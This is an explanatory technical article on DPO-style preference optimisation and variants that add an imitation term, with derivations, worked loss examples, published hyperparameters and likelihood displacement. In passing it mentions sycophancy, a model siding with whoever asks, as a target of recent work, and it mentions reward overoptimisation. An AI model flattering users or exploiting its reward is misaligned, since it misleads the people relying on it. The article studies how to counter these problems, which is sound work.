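# Preference optimisation with an imitation term: how the objectives behave when preference data are few or off-task

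## What are these objectives made of?

Preference optimisation methods train a language model on comparisons. A person or another model marks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the language model more likely to produce responses like the preferred ones. Developers usually do this after pre-training on a large body of text and imitation training on good answers. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages: it fits a separate reward model to the comparisons, then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced both stages with a single loss, DPO, computed directly from the pairs. Many later recipes add a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred response.

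DPO is still in use. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, the textbook author Lambert lists the open model Olmo 3 (November 2025) and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 (December 2025) among the models trained with DPO or a mixture containing it. Lambert thinks the method can produce a solid model, but not the best one.

### The probability of a whole response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of these, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

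$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and $y_t$ is the response's token at position $t$. The policy $\pi$ is the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses. Log-probabilities are never positive, and a value nearer zero means a more likely response. If each token has probability one half, a 100-token response has a log-probability of about −69, and a 200-token response has one of about −139. Long responses therefore have low log-probabilities just because they are long, so some objectives divide the log-probability by the response's length.

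Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given responses. It minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL), $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, averaged over the training examples. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so that the model learns to produce responses rather than prompts. SFT has no negative examples, so it raises the probability of the responses in the dataset whether they are good or mediocre.

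### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The preferred response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The rejected response vaguely mentions light and the atmosphere and calls it basically physics. Rafailov and colleagues point out that judgments of which response is better are often easier to collect than expert answers.

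A pair records which response won and nothing about by how much. To get from wins to scores one needs an assumption about how the labels arise, and the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the chance that one item beats another to its share of their combined strength. Write each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is a reward that may take any value, and shorten the two rewards $r(x,y_w)$ and $r(x,y_l)$ to $r_w$ and $r_l$. The model then becomes

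$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w} + e^{r_l}} = \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A reward one point higher gives 0.73, and one three points higher gives 0.95. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both rewards changes nothing. The derivation of DPO depends on this property. In classic RLHF, developers also use this formula to fit the reward model. They choose the rewards that make the observed labels most probable, which means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs.

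The assumption is made for convenience. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists several ways real preferences depart from it: they change during labelling, depend on framing, combine many qualities into one number, and can form a cycle on complex questions. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards reproduces their choices.

### KL divergence

Training on pairs can push a model far from where it started, so most objectives charge for the distance. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

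$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \| Q)$ is the average of the log-ratio $\log(P/Q)$ over outcomes drawn from $P$. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is not a true distance, because the order of $P$ and $Q$ matters. If $P$ gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and $Q$ gives each 0.5, then $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \| Q)$ is 0.37 and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \| P)$ is 0.51.

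The KL penalty in RLHF measures the divergence from the policy to the reference model, a frozen copy that is usually taken from the checkpoint at which preference training begins. The penalty is large when the policy favours responses that are improbable under the reference model. Lambert shows in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that minimising the SFT loss amounts to minimising the divergence from the data's distribution to the policy, since the two differ only by a constant. This divergence is large when the policy gives low probability to responses that the data contain. An imitation term and a KL penalty therefore differ in both target and direction, though they can look similar. The imitation term pulls the policy towards the preferred responses, while the KL penalty pulls it towards the reference model, and the policy comes second in the first divergence and first in the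 other.

### Deriving DPO

**Step 1: maximise reward under a KL penalty.** The starting point is the objective of classic RLHF:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The policy is trained to produce responses with high reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The penalty is included because a learned reward is accurate only near the kind of responses on which it was fitted, and because without it the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

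**Step 2: solve for the best policy.** Writing the KL divergence as an expected log-ratio and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It does not sum to one, so one divides it by its own sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and subtracts $\log Z(x)$ to compensate. The normaliser $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$. What remains to minimise is a true KL divergence, which reaches zero when the policy equals the normalised denominator:

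$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy is the reference model reweighted by reward. Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The best policy then gives the better response a probability of 0.73 at $\beta = 1$, only 0.52 at $\beta = 10$, and more than 0.9999 at $\beta = 0.1$. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

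**Step 3: read the reward off the policy.** The formula is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

**Step 4: cancel the normaliser.** The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it drops out. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and taking the negative log-likelihood of the labels yields the DPO loss:

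$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the preference margin. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred and rejected responses log-probabilities of −40 and −42, and the policy, after some training, gives them −38 and −45. The log-ratios are +2 and −3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.5, the implied probability that the preferred response wins is 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. At the start of training, when the policy and reference model are identical, the margin is zero and the loss is 0.69. Computing the loss takes four log-probabilities per pair, and training needs neither a reward model nor responses generated by the policy.

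Under mild assumptions, restricting rewards to log-ratio form loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards which differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt imply the same preferences and the same best policy, and that every group of rewards related in this way includes one in log-ratio form.

The derivation makes two other idealisations. Step 2 searches over all possible distributions, but a real network with shared parameters cannot set each response's probability independently. Step 4 recovers the right policy if the preference probabilities are right for all the responses under consideration, but a dataset labels only some of them. With fewer pairs, the outcome depends more on how training affects responses that appear in none of them.

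### The general template

DPO is one way of filling in a common form. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, writes most pairwise methods as a loss function $\ell$ applied to the difference between two scores; of the 33 methods compared there, ten, DPO among them, turn out to be algebraically equivalent. An imitation term does not fit inside such a difference, because it depends on the preferred response alone. It has to stand beside it:

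$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]}_{\text{margin loss}} + \lambda\, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]}_{\text{imitation term}} + \kappa\, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\big]}_{\text{explicit constraint}}$$

In DPO the score is $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ and $\ell(\Delta) = -\log \sigma(\Delta)$. Its divergence constraint is implicit, because the reference model appears in the log-ratios and $\kappa$ is zero. Other objectives remove the reference model from the score and either add the last term explicitly or have no divergence constraint. An explicit penalty takes more compute, since estimating it normally requires sampling responses from the policy and comparing their log-probabilities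 under the two models.

The margin loss is meant to teach the policy which of two responses is better. The margin can widen even while both responses lose probability, so the imitation term is meant to keep the preferred response likely in absolute terms. The divergence constraint is meant to preserve what the reference model could already do.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, arrived at the first two parts from theory and named the result Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). Their imitation term may copy any "baseline policy" that the data cover well; in their experiments they chose the preferred responses, which gives the template above. Notation varies between works:

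| Symbol | Meaning | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| $y_w,\ y_l$ | preferred and rejected response | $y_c,\ y_r$ in Lambert's lectures |
| $\beta$ | price of drift, inside the log-ratios | also $\beta$ in Liu and colleagues |
| $\lambda$ | weight of the imitation term | $\alpha$ in Lambert; $\eta\beta$ in Liu and colleagues |
| $\kappa$ | weight of an explicit KL penalty | $\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}$ in Lambert |

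A value of $\lambda$ chosen for one recipe may need to be rescaled for another. Lambert's version averages the imitation term over tokens, while the template sums it over the response. For a 200-token response, the same $\lambda$ therefore gives the imitation term 200 times as much weight in the summed form.

### Few pairs, off-task pairs and off-policy pairs

No agreed threshold separates few pairs from many. Lambert gives about a million prompts as an example budget for preference tuning, and warns that such figures vary widely. By that standard, a set of several thousand pairs is small and a set of a few hundred is very small. The count can mislead because it doesn't measure coverage, which is how well the pairs represent the prompts and responses on which people will later judge the policy. Ten thousand pairs built on near-identical prompts may cover less of a task than one thousand varied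 ones.

Pairs are off-task when their prompts, or the criteria behind their labels, belong to a task other than the target.

*Example: a developer wants a better mathematics model and trains it on preferences between chat answers, where the labellers rewarded warmth and clarity.*

Liu and colleagues' formal set-up allows for part of this. The prompts used to judge the policy may follow a different distribution from those in the dataset, but the true reward is the same for both. Their framework therefore covers a change in prompts but not in what counts as a good answer.

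In reinforcement learning, data are on-policy only if the current version of the model produced them. The RLHF Book's *Definitions & Background* notes that people who work on preference tuning use the term more loosely, to include responses from the checkpoint at which preference training began. Responses from any other model are off-policy.

*Example: the same developer trains the same mathematics model on pairs of mathematics answers, both written by another model.*

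These pairs are on-task because the problems and the standard of correctness are the right ones, but the wording may be unlike anything the model in training would produce. Such data are common. Lambert, for example, describes pairs whose preferred response came from Qwen3-32B and whose rejected response came from the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B, an approach Olmo 3's developers adopted. In the original DPO recipe, by contrast, the reference model writes both responses and people then label them. For public datasets whose source model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses, which narrows the gap between the model and the data.

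The two mismatches need different fixes. If the developer in the first example had the mathematics model answer the chat prompts and sent its answers out for labelling, the new pairs would be on-policy but would still contain no mathematics.

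## How do the main variants differ?

Some variants add an imitation term to the DPO loss. Others drop the reference model and rely on imitation to keep the policy from drifting too far. A single preference pair, with 10 tokens in each response, shows the consequences of each choice. Partway through training, the policy gives the preferred response a log-probability of −20 and the rejected response −30. The reference model, from which the policy started, gives them −18 and −22.

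The DPO log-ratios are −2 for the preferred response and −8 for the rejected one, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.6 and the loss is 0.44, down from 0.69 at the start of training. The loss fell even though the preferred response is now about seven times less likely than it was. This is because the rejected response's probability fell by a larger factor, and the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios.

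In the formulas below, $u_w$ and $u_l$ are the policy's log-probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses, $v_w$ and $v_l$ are the reference model's, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. Each formula gives the loss for one pair, and training averages it over the dataset. In this notation DPO is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[(u_w - v_w) - (u_l - v_l)]\big)$$

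### Variants that add a term to DPO

**DPO plus NLL.** The plainest addition is the imitation term itself. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, trained a model on school mathematics and science questions with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO+NLL}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{u_w}{|y_w|}$$

The DPO part has no division by length, so the imitation term weighs less against it when responses are long.

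The method runs in rounds. The current model writes 30 solutions to each mathematics problem, and the researchers check the final answers against the known answers and pair correct solutions with incorrect ones. The model trained on those pairs writes the solutions for the next round and serves as its reference model. The DPO term therefore discourages drift within a round, but after four rounds no term in the loss refers to the original model.

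**RPO.** Liu and colleagues reach almost the same loss by a different route, a worst-case argument about the reward. With the preferred responses as the text to imitate, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \eta\beta\, u_w$$

The formula does not divide by length, and the weight of the imitation term increases with $\beta$. A developer who used the initial model's responses as the baseline would pull the policy back towards its starting point rather than towards the preferred response in each pair.

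The abbreviation RPO can be confusing because it has several meanings. The R stands for "reasoning" in Pang and colleagues' Iterative RPO and for "regularized" in Liu and colleagues' RPO. Gaikwad cites a third RPO, Reward-aware Preference Optimization, a framework covering several losses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses plain "RPO" for the loss of Pang and colleagues.

**DPOP.** This variant penalises the policy only when the preferred response has become less likely than it was under the reference model. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), which translates preference losses into logical formulas, gives the penalty as a weight times $\max(0, v_w - u_w)$. Placed beside the log-ratios, with $\beta$ multiplying everything, it yields

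$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[(u_w - v_w) - (u_l - v_l) - \gamma \max(0,\, v_w - u_w)]\big)$$

Pal and colleagues, who developed DPOP, set the penalty weight $\gamma$ to whole numbers between 5 and 500. The penalty applies only while the policy gives the preferred response a lower probability than the reference model does, whereas an NLL term keeps pushing that probability up however high it already is. If another model wrote the preferred response and the reference model gives it a very low probability, DPOP's penalty does nothing to make it likely. DPOP is therefore less useful than an NLL term for teaching the policy unfamiliar answers.

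### Variants without a reference model

**SLiC-HF.** Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, worked on summaries of Reddit posts and used a hinge loss, which falls to exactly zero once the preferred response is far enough ahead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SLiC\text{-}HF}} = \max(0,\; \delta - u_w + u_l) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{target}} \mid x)$$

With $\delta = 1$, the value used in the experiments, the first part stops training on a pair once the preferred response leads by one unit of log-probability. DPO's logistic loss never reaches zero, so it keeps widening a margin that is already large, though more weakly as the margin grows.

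The second part trains the model to imitate a target response, which need not be the preferred response of the pair. Zhao and colleagues tried two targets, the human-written summary from the SFT data and the best of eight samples from the fine-tuned model. The choice made little difference. When a ranking model picked the pairs, an automatic judge preferred the policy's summaries to the human ones 86.2% of the time with the human-written targets and 85.5% with the best samples. When a reward model picked the pairs, the figures were 82.4% and 83.5%.

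Zhao and colleagues describe the imitation term as a way to keep the policy near the fine-tuned model without storing a second copy of its weights. That description fits the second target best, because in that case the fine-tuned model wrote the text being imitated. With either target, the imitation term directly penalises a fall in the probability of the preferred response only when that response is the target.

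**CPO.** Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, built their loss for machine translation. They wanted to avoid DPO's need to store and run two models. If the reference model gave every response the same probability, $v_w$ and $v_l$ would be equal and would cancel. Their loss makes that substitution and adds an NLL term with a weight of one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(u_w - u_l)\big) - u_w$$

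Xu and colleagues support the substitution by proving that the preference part of CPO is, up to a constant, an upper bound on a DPO loss whose reference model is an ideal policy that already matches the preferred data. Lowering this bound limits how high that DPO loss can be. But the ideal policy is the goal of training, whereas ordinary DPO uses the starting checkpoint as its reference, so the proof does not guarantee that the policy stays near that checkpoint.

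The NLL term comes from a constraint in the same derivation. Xu and colleagues require the divergence from the preferred data's distribution to the policy to stay below a small number. SFT minimises this same divergence. CPO's constraint therefore ties the policy to the preferred data rather than to a reference model.

**ORPO.** Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, merged SFT and preference training into one stage, so that a pre-trained model learns to answer and to prefer at the same time. Their score starts from the average log-probability per token. Write $p = \exp(u/|y|)$, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The odds are $p/(1-p)$, and the loss is

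$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\frac{u_w}{|y_w|} - \mu \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log \frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)$$

ORPO applies the adjustable weight $\mu$ ($\lambda$ in Hong and colleagues' notation) to the preference term, so imitation dominates when $\mu$ is small. *RainbowPO* (2024), a framework that sorts the proposed improvements to DPO into components, groups ORPO with CPO because both combine an SFT loss with a preference loss that needs no reference model.

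Odds and probabilities are nearly equal when $p$ is small and separate as $p$ approaches one. This difference adds a factor of $1/(1-p)$ for each response to the gradient of ORPO's preference term. The factor rises from 1.2 at $p = 0.135$ to 10 at $p = 0.9$, so the term pushes hardest on responses to which the policy already assigns high probability. Hong and colleagues write that the factor amplifies the gradient when the likelihood is low, which is the opposite of what their formula implies.

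### The variants side by side

| Objective | Reference model | What it imitates | Division by length | Where the divergence constraint sits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | yes | nothing | none | in the log-ratios |
| DPO plus NLL | yes; a new one each round in the iterative version | preferred response | imitation term only | in the log-ratios |
| RPO | yes | a baseline policy; in the experiments, preferred responses | none in the formula | in the log-ratios |
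| DPOP | yes | nothing | none | in the log-ratios, plus a one-sided penalty on the preferred response |
| SLiC-HF | no | SFT target or best-ranked sample | none in the formula | the imitation term takes its place |
| CPO | no | preferred response | none in the formula | in the imitation term, towards the preferred data |
| ORPO | no | preferred response | both parts | no separate constraint; only the imitation term |

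Response length matters more in objectives without a reference model. In DPO, a long response has a low log-probability under both the policy and the reference model, so most of the effect of length cancels in the log-ratio. CPO and SLiC-HF compare the policy's summed log-probabilities directly, so the effect remains.

*Example: the preferred response has 20 tokens and the rejected one has 10. The policy gives them average log-probabilities of −2 and −3 per token, so it finds the preferred response more likely word for word.*

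The totals are −40 and −30, so with $\beta = 0.1$ CPO's margin is −1.0, as if the policy preferred the wrong response. ORPO compares the averages, so its margin is 1.09.

### One pair under each loss

The table uses the earlier pair of 10-token responses. "Before" is the start of training, when the policy matches the reference model. "After" is the point at which the log-probability of the preferred response has fallen from −18 to −20 and that of the rejected response from −22 to −30. Where a loss has two parts, the preference part comes first.

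| Objective | Settings | Before | After | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.69 | 0.44 | falls |
| DPO plus NLL | $\beta = 0.1$, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.69 + 1.80 = 2.49 | 0.44 + 2.00 = 2.44 | falls slightly |
| RPO | $\beta = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.005$ | 0.69 + 0.01 = 0.70 | 0.44 + 0.01 = 0.45 | falls |
| DPOP | $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma = 5$ | 0.69 | 0.91 | rises |
| SLiC-HF | $\delta = 1$, target = preferred response | 0 + 18$\lambda$ | 0 + 20$\lambda$ | rises |
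| CPO | $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.51 + 18 = 18.51 | 0.31 + 20 = 20.31 | rises |
| ORPO | $\mu = 0.1$ | 0.05 + 1.80 = 1.85 | 0.03 + 2.00 = 2.03 | rises |

For DPOP, the difference in log-ratios is 6. The preferred response has fallen 2 below its reference value, so at a weight of 5 the penalty is 10. The bracket is therefore −4, the margin −0.4 and the loss 0.91. The weight of 5 is the smallest that Pal and colleagues used. At 50, the margin would be −9.4, and the penalty would far outweigh the comparison with the rejected response until the preferred response rose back towards its reference value.

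ORPO's preference term falls from 0.49 to 0.29 before weighting. At $\mu = 0.1$ that lowers the loss by only 0.02, while the imitation term has worsened by 0.2 per token. In SLiC-HF, the preferred response already led by 4 at the start and the required lead is 1, so the hinge is zero throughout and only the imitation term would train the policy on this pair.

With DPO plus NLL, the total loss falls even though the preferred response has lost probability, because the DPO part improves by 0.26 and the imitation term worsens by only 0.20. For this pair, the total would rise only with $\alpha$ above about 1.3. The imitation term penalises a drop in the preferred response's probability, but whether that penalty outweighs the DPO improvement depends on the weight, the length and how far the rejected response's probability has fallen. The table compares two points and doesn't show which path training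 takes between them. In the training runs of Pang and colleagues, with $\alpha = 1$, the preferred responses gained probability.

Length normalisation alone can change the result. If a developer averaged CPO's imitation term over tokens, the total for this pair would be 2.31 both before and after.

### Which variants are really the same?

Some preference losses could be the same loss in different notation. Gaikwad tests for this by reducing each pairwise method to three operations on the margin: adding a term to each response's score, multiplying the margin by a weight, and passing it through a function that never reverses the order. Two methods count as equivalent if they always rank two responses in the same order. Of the 33 methods, 25 reduce to 14 distinct forms. The other eight either do not reduce or fall outside the scheme, for instance because a pair's weight depends on the rest of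 the batch.

The group of methods equivalent to DPO includes SPPO, which was derived from a two-player game but whose margin can be turned into DPO's with a little algebra. A developer who switches between methods in this group should not expect a different optimum. Gaikwad recommends choosing among them by numerical stability and ease of implementation, but warns that their gradients may still differ in size, so training can end at different parameters.

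The results for the variants in this section are weaker. ORPO falls into the same class as SimPO, which has no reference model or imitation term and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. Both rank responses in the same order, because the odds rise whenever the probability rises, but they measure the gap between responses differently. Suppose one pair of responses has average token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and another has 0.2 and 0.17. The gap in log-probability, which SimPO uses, is larger for the second pair (0.16 against 0.12), while the gap in log-odds, which ORPO uses, is four times larger for the first (0.81 against 0.20). The two losses would therefore concentrate training on different pairs.

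Gaikwad's procedure gives CPO and SLiC-HF separate forms, although both score a response by its total log-probability and their preference parts therefore agree on every pair. The separation seems to come from their different loss functions, which the procedure records along with the scores. The classes are better read as a rough guide than as a list of interchangeable methods.

The larger limitation is that the scheme covers only margins, which do not include the imitation term. Gaikwad compares only ORPO's odds-ratio term with SimPO, and that term is the smaller part of ORPO's loss at the weights Hong and colleagues used. Adding an NLL term to any method in DPO's class would change which policy minimises the loss, so equivalence to DPO does not imply equivalence to DPO plus NLL.

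### Weights in published recipes

In 2024 several groups released or described models trained with such a sum, starting from base models that are now old. Pang and colleagues started from Llama-2-70B-Chat. They tried imitation weights of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 when training the first round's model, then used 1 in all their experiments. For the mathematics problems they used $\beta = 0.1$ and built 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round from about 7,500 training questions.

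*AIPO* (2024) adds a length-averaged NLL term to a modified DPO loss, citing Pang and colleagues and Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 as precedents. Without the term, the modified loss had improved the model's performance even though the log-probabilities of both responses fell. The stated reason for adding the term is that rapid changes in the output distribution may be unstable.

Xu and colleagues used CPO to train ALMA-13B-R, a translation model with 13 billion parameters, updating only 12 million of them. For each sentence they collected a human translation, one from GPT-4 and one from the model they were about to train. Two automatic quality metrics scored all three, and the best and worst became the preference pair. The imitation term therefore copied the highest-scoring translation, which was not always the human one. For translations into English, one metric rated the model's output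 before CPO training above the human translation in 73% of cases. By that measure, imitating every human translation would have meant copying many that were worse than what the model could already produce. The imitation term had a weight of 1, with $\beta = 0.1$.

Hong and colleagues released two versions of Mistral-ORPO, both built on Mistral 7B and trained on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They weighted the preference term at 0.1 for Mistral, 0.2 for Llama-2 7B and 0.25 for the smaller Phi-2, so the imitation term had four to ten times as much weight.

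The Zephyr models were trained without the imitation term. Their developers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on chat data and then ran plain DPO on UltraFeedback, so imitation ended before preference training began. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers, the first Mistral-ORPO model scored 11.3% and Zephyr-beta 11.0%, each with an uncertainty of about one point, so the result does not favour either recipe. Liu and colleagues reused the Zephyr training set-ups and added their imitation term with $\eta = 0.005$, a value they chose by comparing performance on the test split of the preference data.

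These weights mean little until one allows for length and for $\beta$. A fairer comparison asks how strongly each part of the loss pushes up the preferred response's log-probability when training starts. DPO's push is $\beta/2$, or 0.05 at $\beta = 0.1$. For a 200-token response:

- the imitation term of Pang and colleagues adds 0.005, a tenth of DPO's push;
- RPO's adds 0.0005 if $\beta$ is 0.1, a hundredth of DPO's push;
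- CPO's adds 1 if one applies the formula as written, while its preference part pushes with at most 0.1.

Pang and colleagues train mainly on a preference loss and add imitation as a small correction, whereas CPO and ORPO mostly do supervised fine-tuning and adjust it by comparing the preferred response with the rejected one.

More recent work still uses the sum. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (October 2026) aims to reduce a model's tendency to side with whoever is asking. It uses the loss of Pang and colleagues, alternates between building new pairs and updating the model, and reports that the version with the imitation term outperformed plain DPO in that setting. Developers no longer need to write the loss themselves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* shows how to request it in TRL, a widely used open-source training library, by listing the DPO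 and SFT losses with a weight of 1.0 each. Lambert points out that adding an NLL term on the winning response also works for reward models, because it keeps the model able to predict text while it learns to score it.

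## What does the preference margin reward?

Because the DPO margin is a difference, the loss can fall while both responses lose probability, as in the last section's example. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, so whatever the two rated responses lose goes to responses that nobody compared, and whether this does harm depends on which of those gain.

### A third response that nobody rated

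Liu and colleagues use a small example with no prompt and only three possible responses, a, b and c. Their true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The dataset is a single pair in which a beat b. The reference model gives a and b the same probability, so its terms cancel and the DPO loss becomes

$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(a)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss falls to zero as $\pi(b)$ goes to zero, whether a has all of the remaining probability or shares it with c.

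| Policy | a | b | c | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.675 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| The policy that minimises the RPO loss | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The policy in the middle row agrees perfectly with the only label in the dataset, but it is worse than the reference model because it gives the worst available response half the time. RPO's imitation term rules this policy out, because the term keeps improving until response a has all the probability. The KL penalty in DPO's derivation does not, because the loss applies that penalty only through the responses in the pairs.

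*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that many different policies can minimise the DPO loss. Given any policy that does, we can multiply the probabilities of each prompt's responses in the dataset by a common factor and spread the remaining probability over the other responses in any way, and the new policy will also minimise the loss. A dataset with few responses per prompt therefore leaves most of the policy's behaviour unspecified.

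These results describe where the loss is lowest, but training may not end at a bad minimum. A model gives each option a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If a, b and c each had a separate, trainable logit, every DPO step would raise a's logit, lower b's by the same amount and leave c's unchanged. Starting from the reference model, a's probability would climb towards 1 and c's would shrink. A real network has no separate logit for each response, so a step that changes one response's probability also changes others. Kim and colleagues found that one training step on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred response, lowered that of the rejected one and barely changed those of unrelated responses, but it also noticeably raised the probability of a response similar in meaning to the preferred one. When they took a step on a whole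 batch of pairs, many of the preferred responses lost probability.

### Training "No" over "Never"

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It occurs when training lowers both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses. They call it benign if the responses that become more likely are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse, for instance opposite in meaning.

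Earlier work attributed the fall in the preferred response's probability to limited model capacity, long responses, interference between training examples or the preceding SFT stage. Razin and colleagues removed most of these possible causes. They asked models whether they agreed with a statement and had them answer in one token. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

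| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | No with a leading space; Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of No; yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of Yes |
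| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of Sure; Maybe, No, Never |

The preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 in every setting. When the preferred and dispreferred tokens differed in meaning, as with Yes and No, harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes" became more likely. When the two tokens were close in meaning, the opposite answer became more likely. Razin and colleagues found similar results without the SFT stage, and with IPO, another margin loss, in place of DPO.

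A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list, called the unembedding. A token's score, or logit, is the inner product of the two lists, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never". The subtraction cancels what the two words share, which is most of their meaning, and the remaining direction may point towards "Yes".

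*Example: suppose that unembeddings have two entries, the first for how negative a word is and the second for how plain it is. No is (2, 1), Never is (3, 0) and Yes is (−2, 1).*

No minus Never is (−1, 1). Moving the hidden embedding by that amount changes each logit by the inner product of (−1, 1) with the token's unembedding:

| Token | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
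|---|---|---|---|
| No | −1 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Never | −3 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Yes | +3 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

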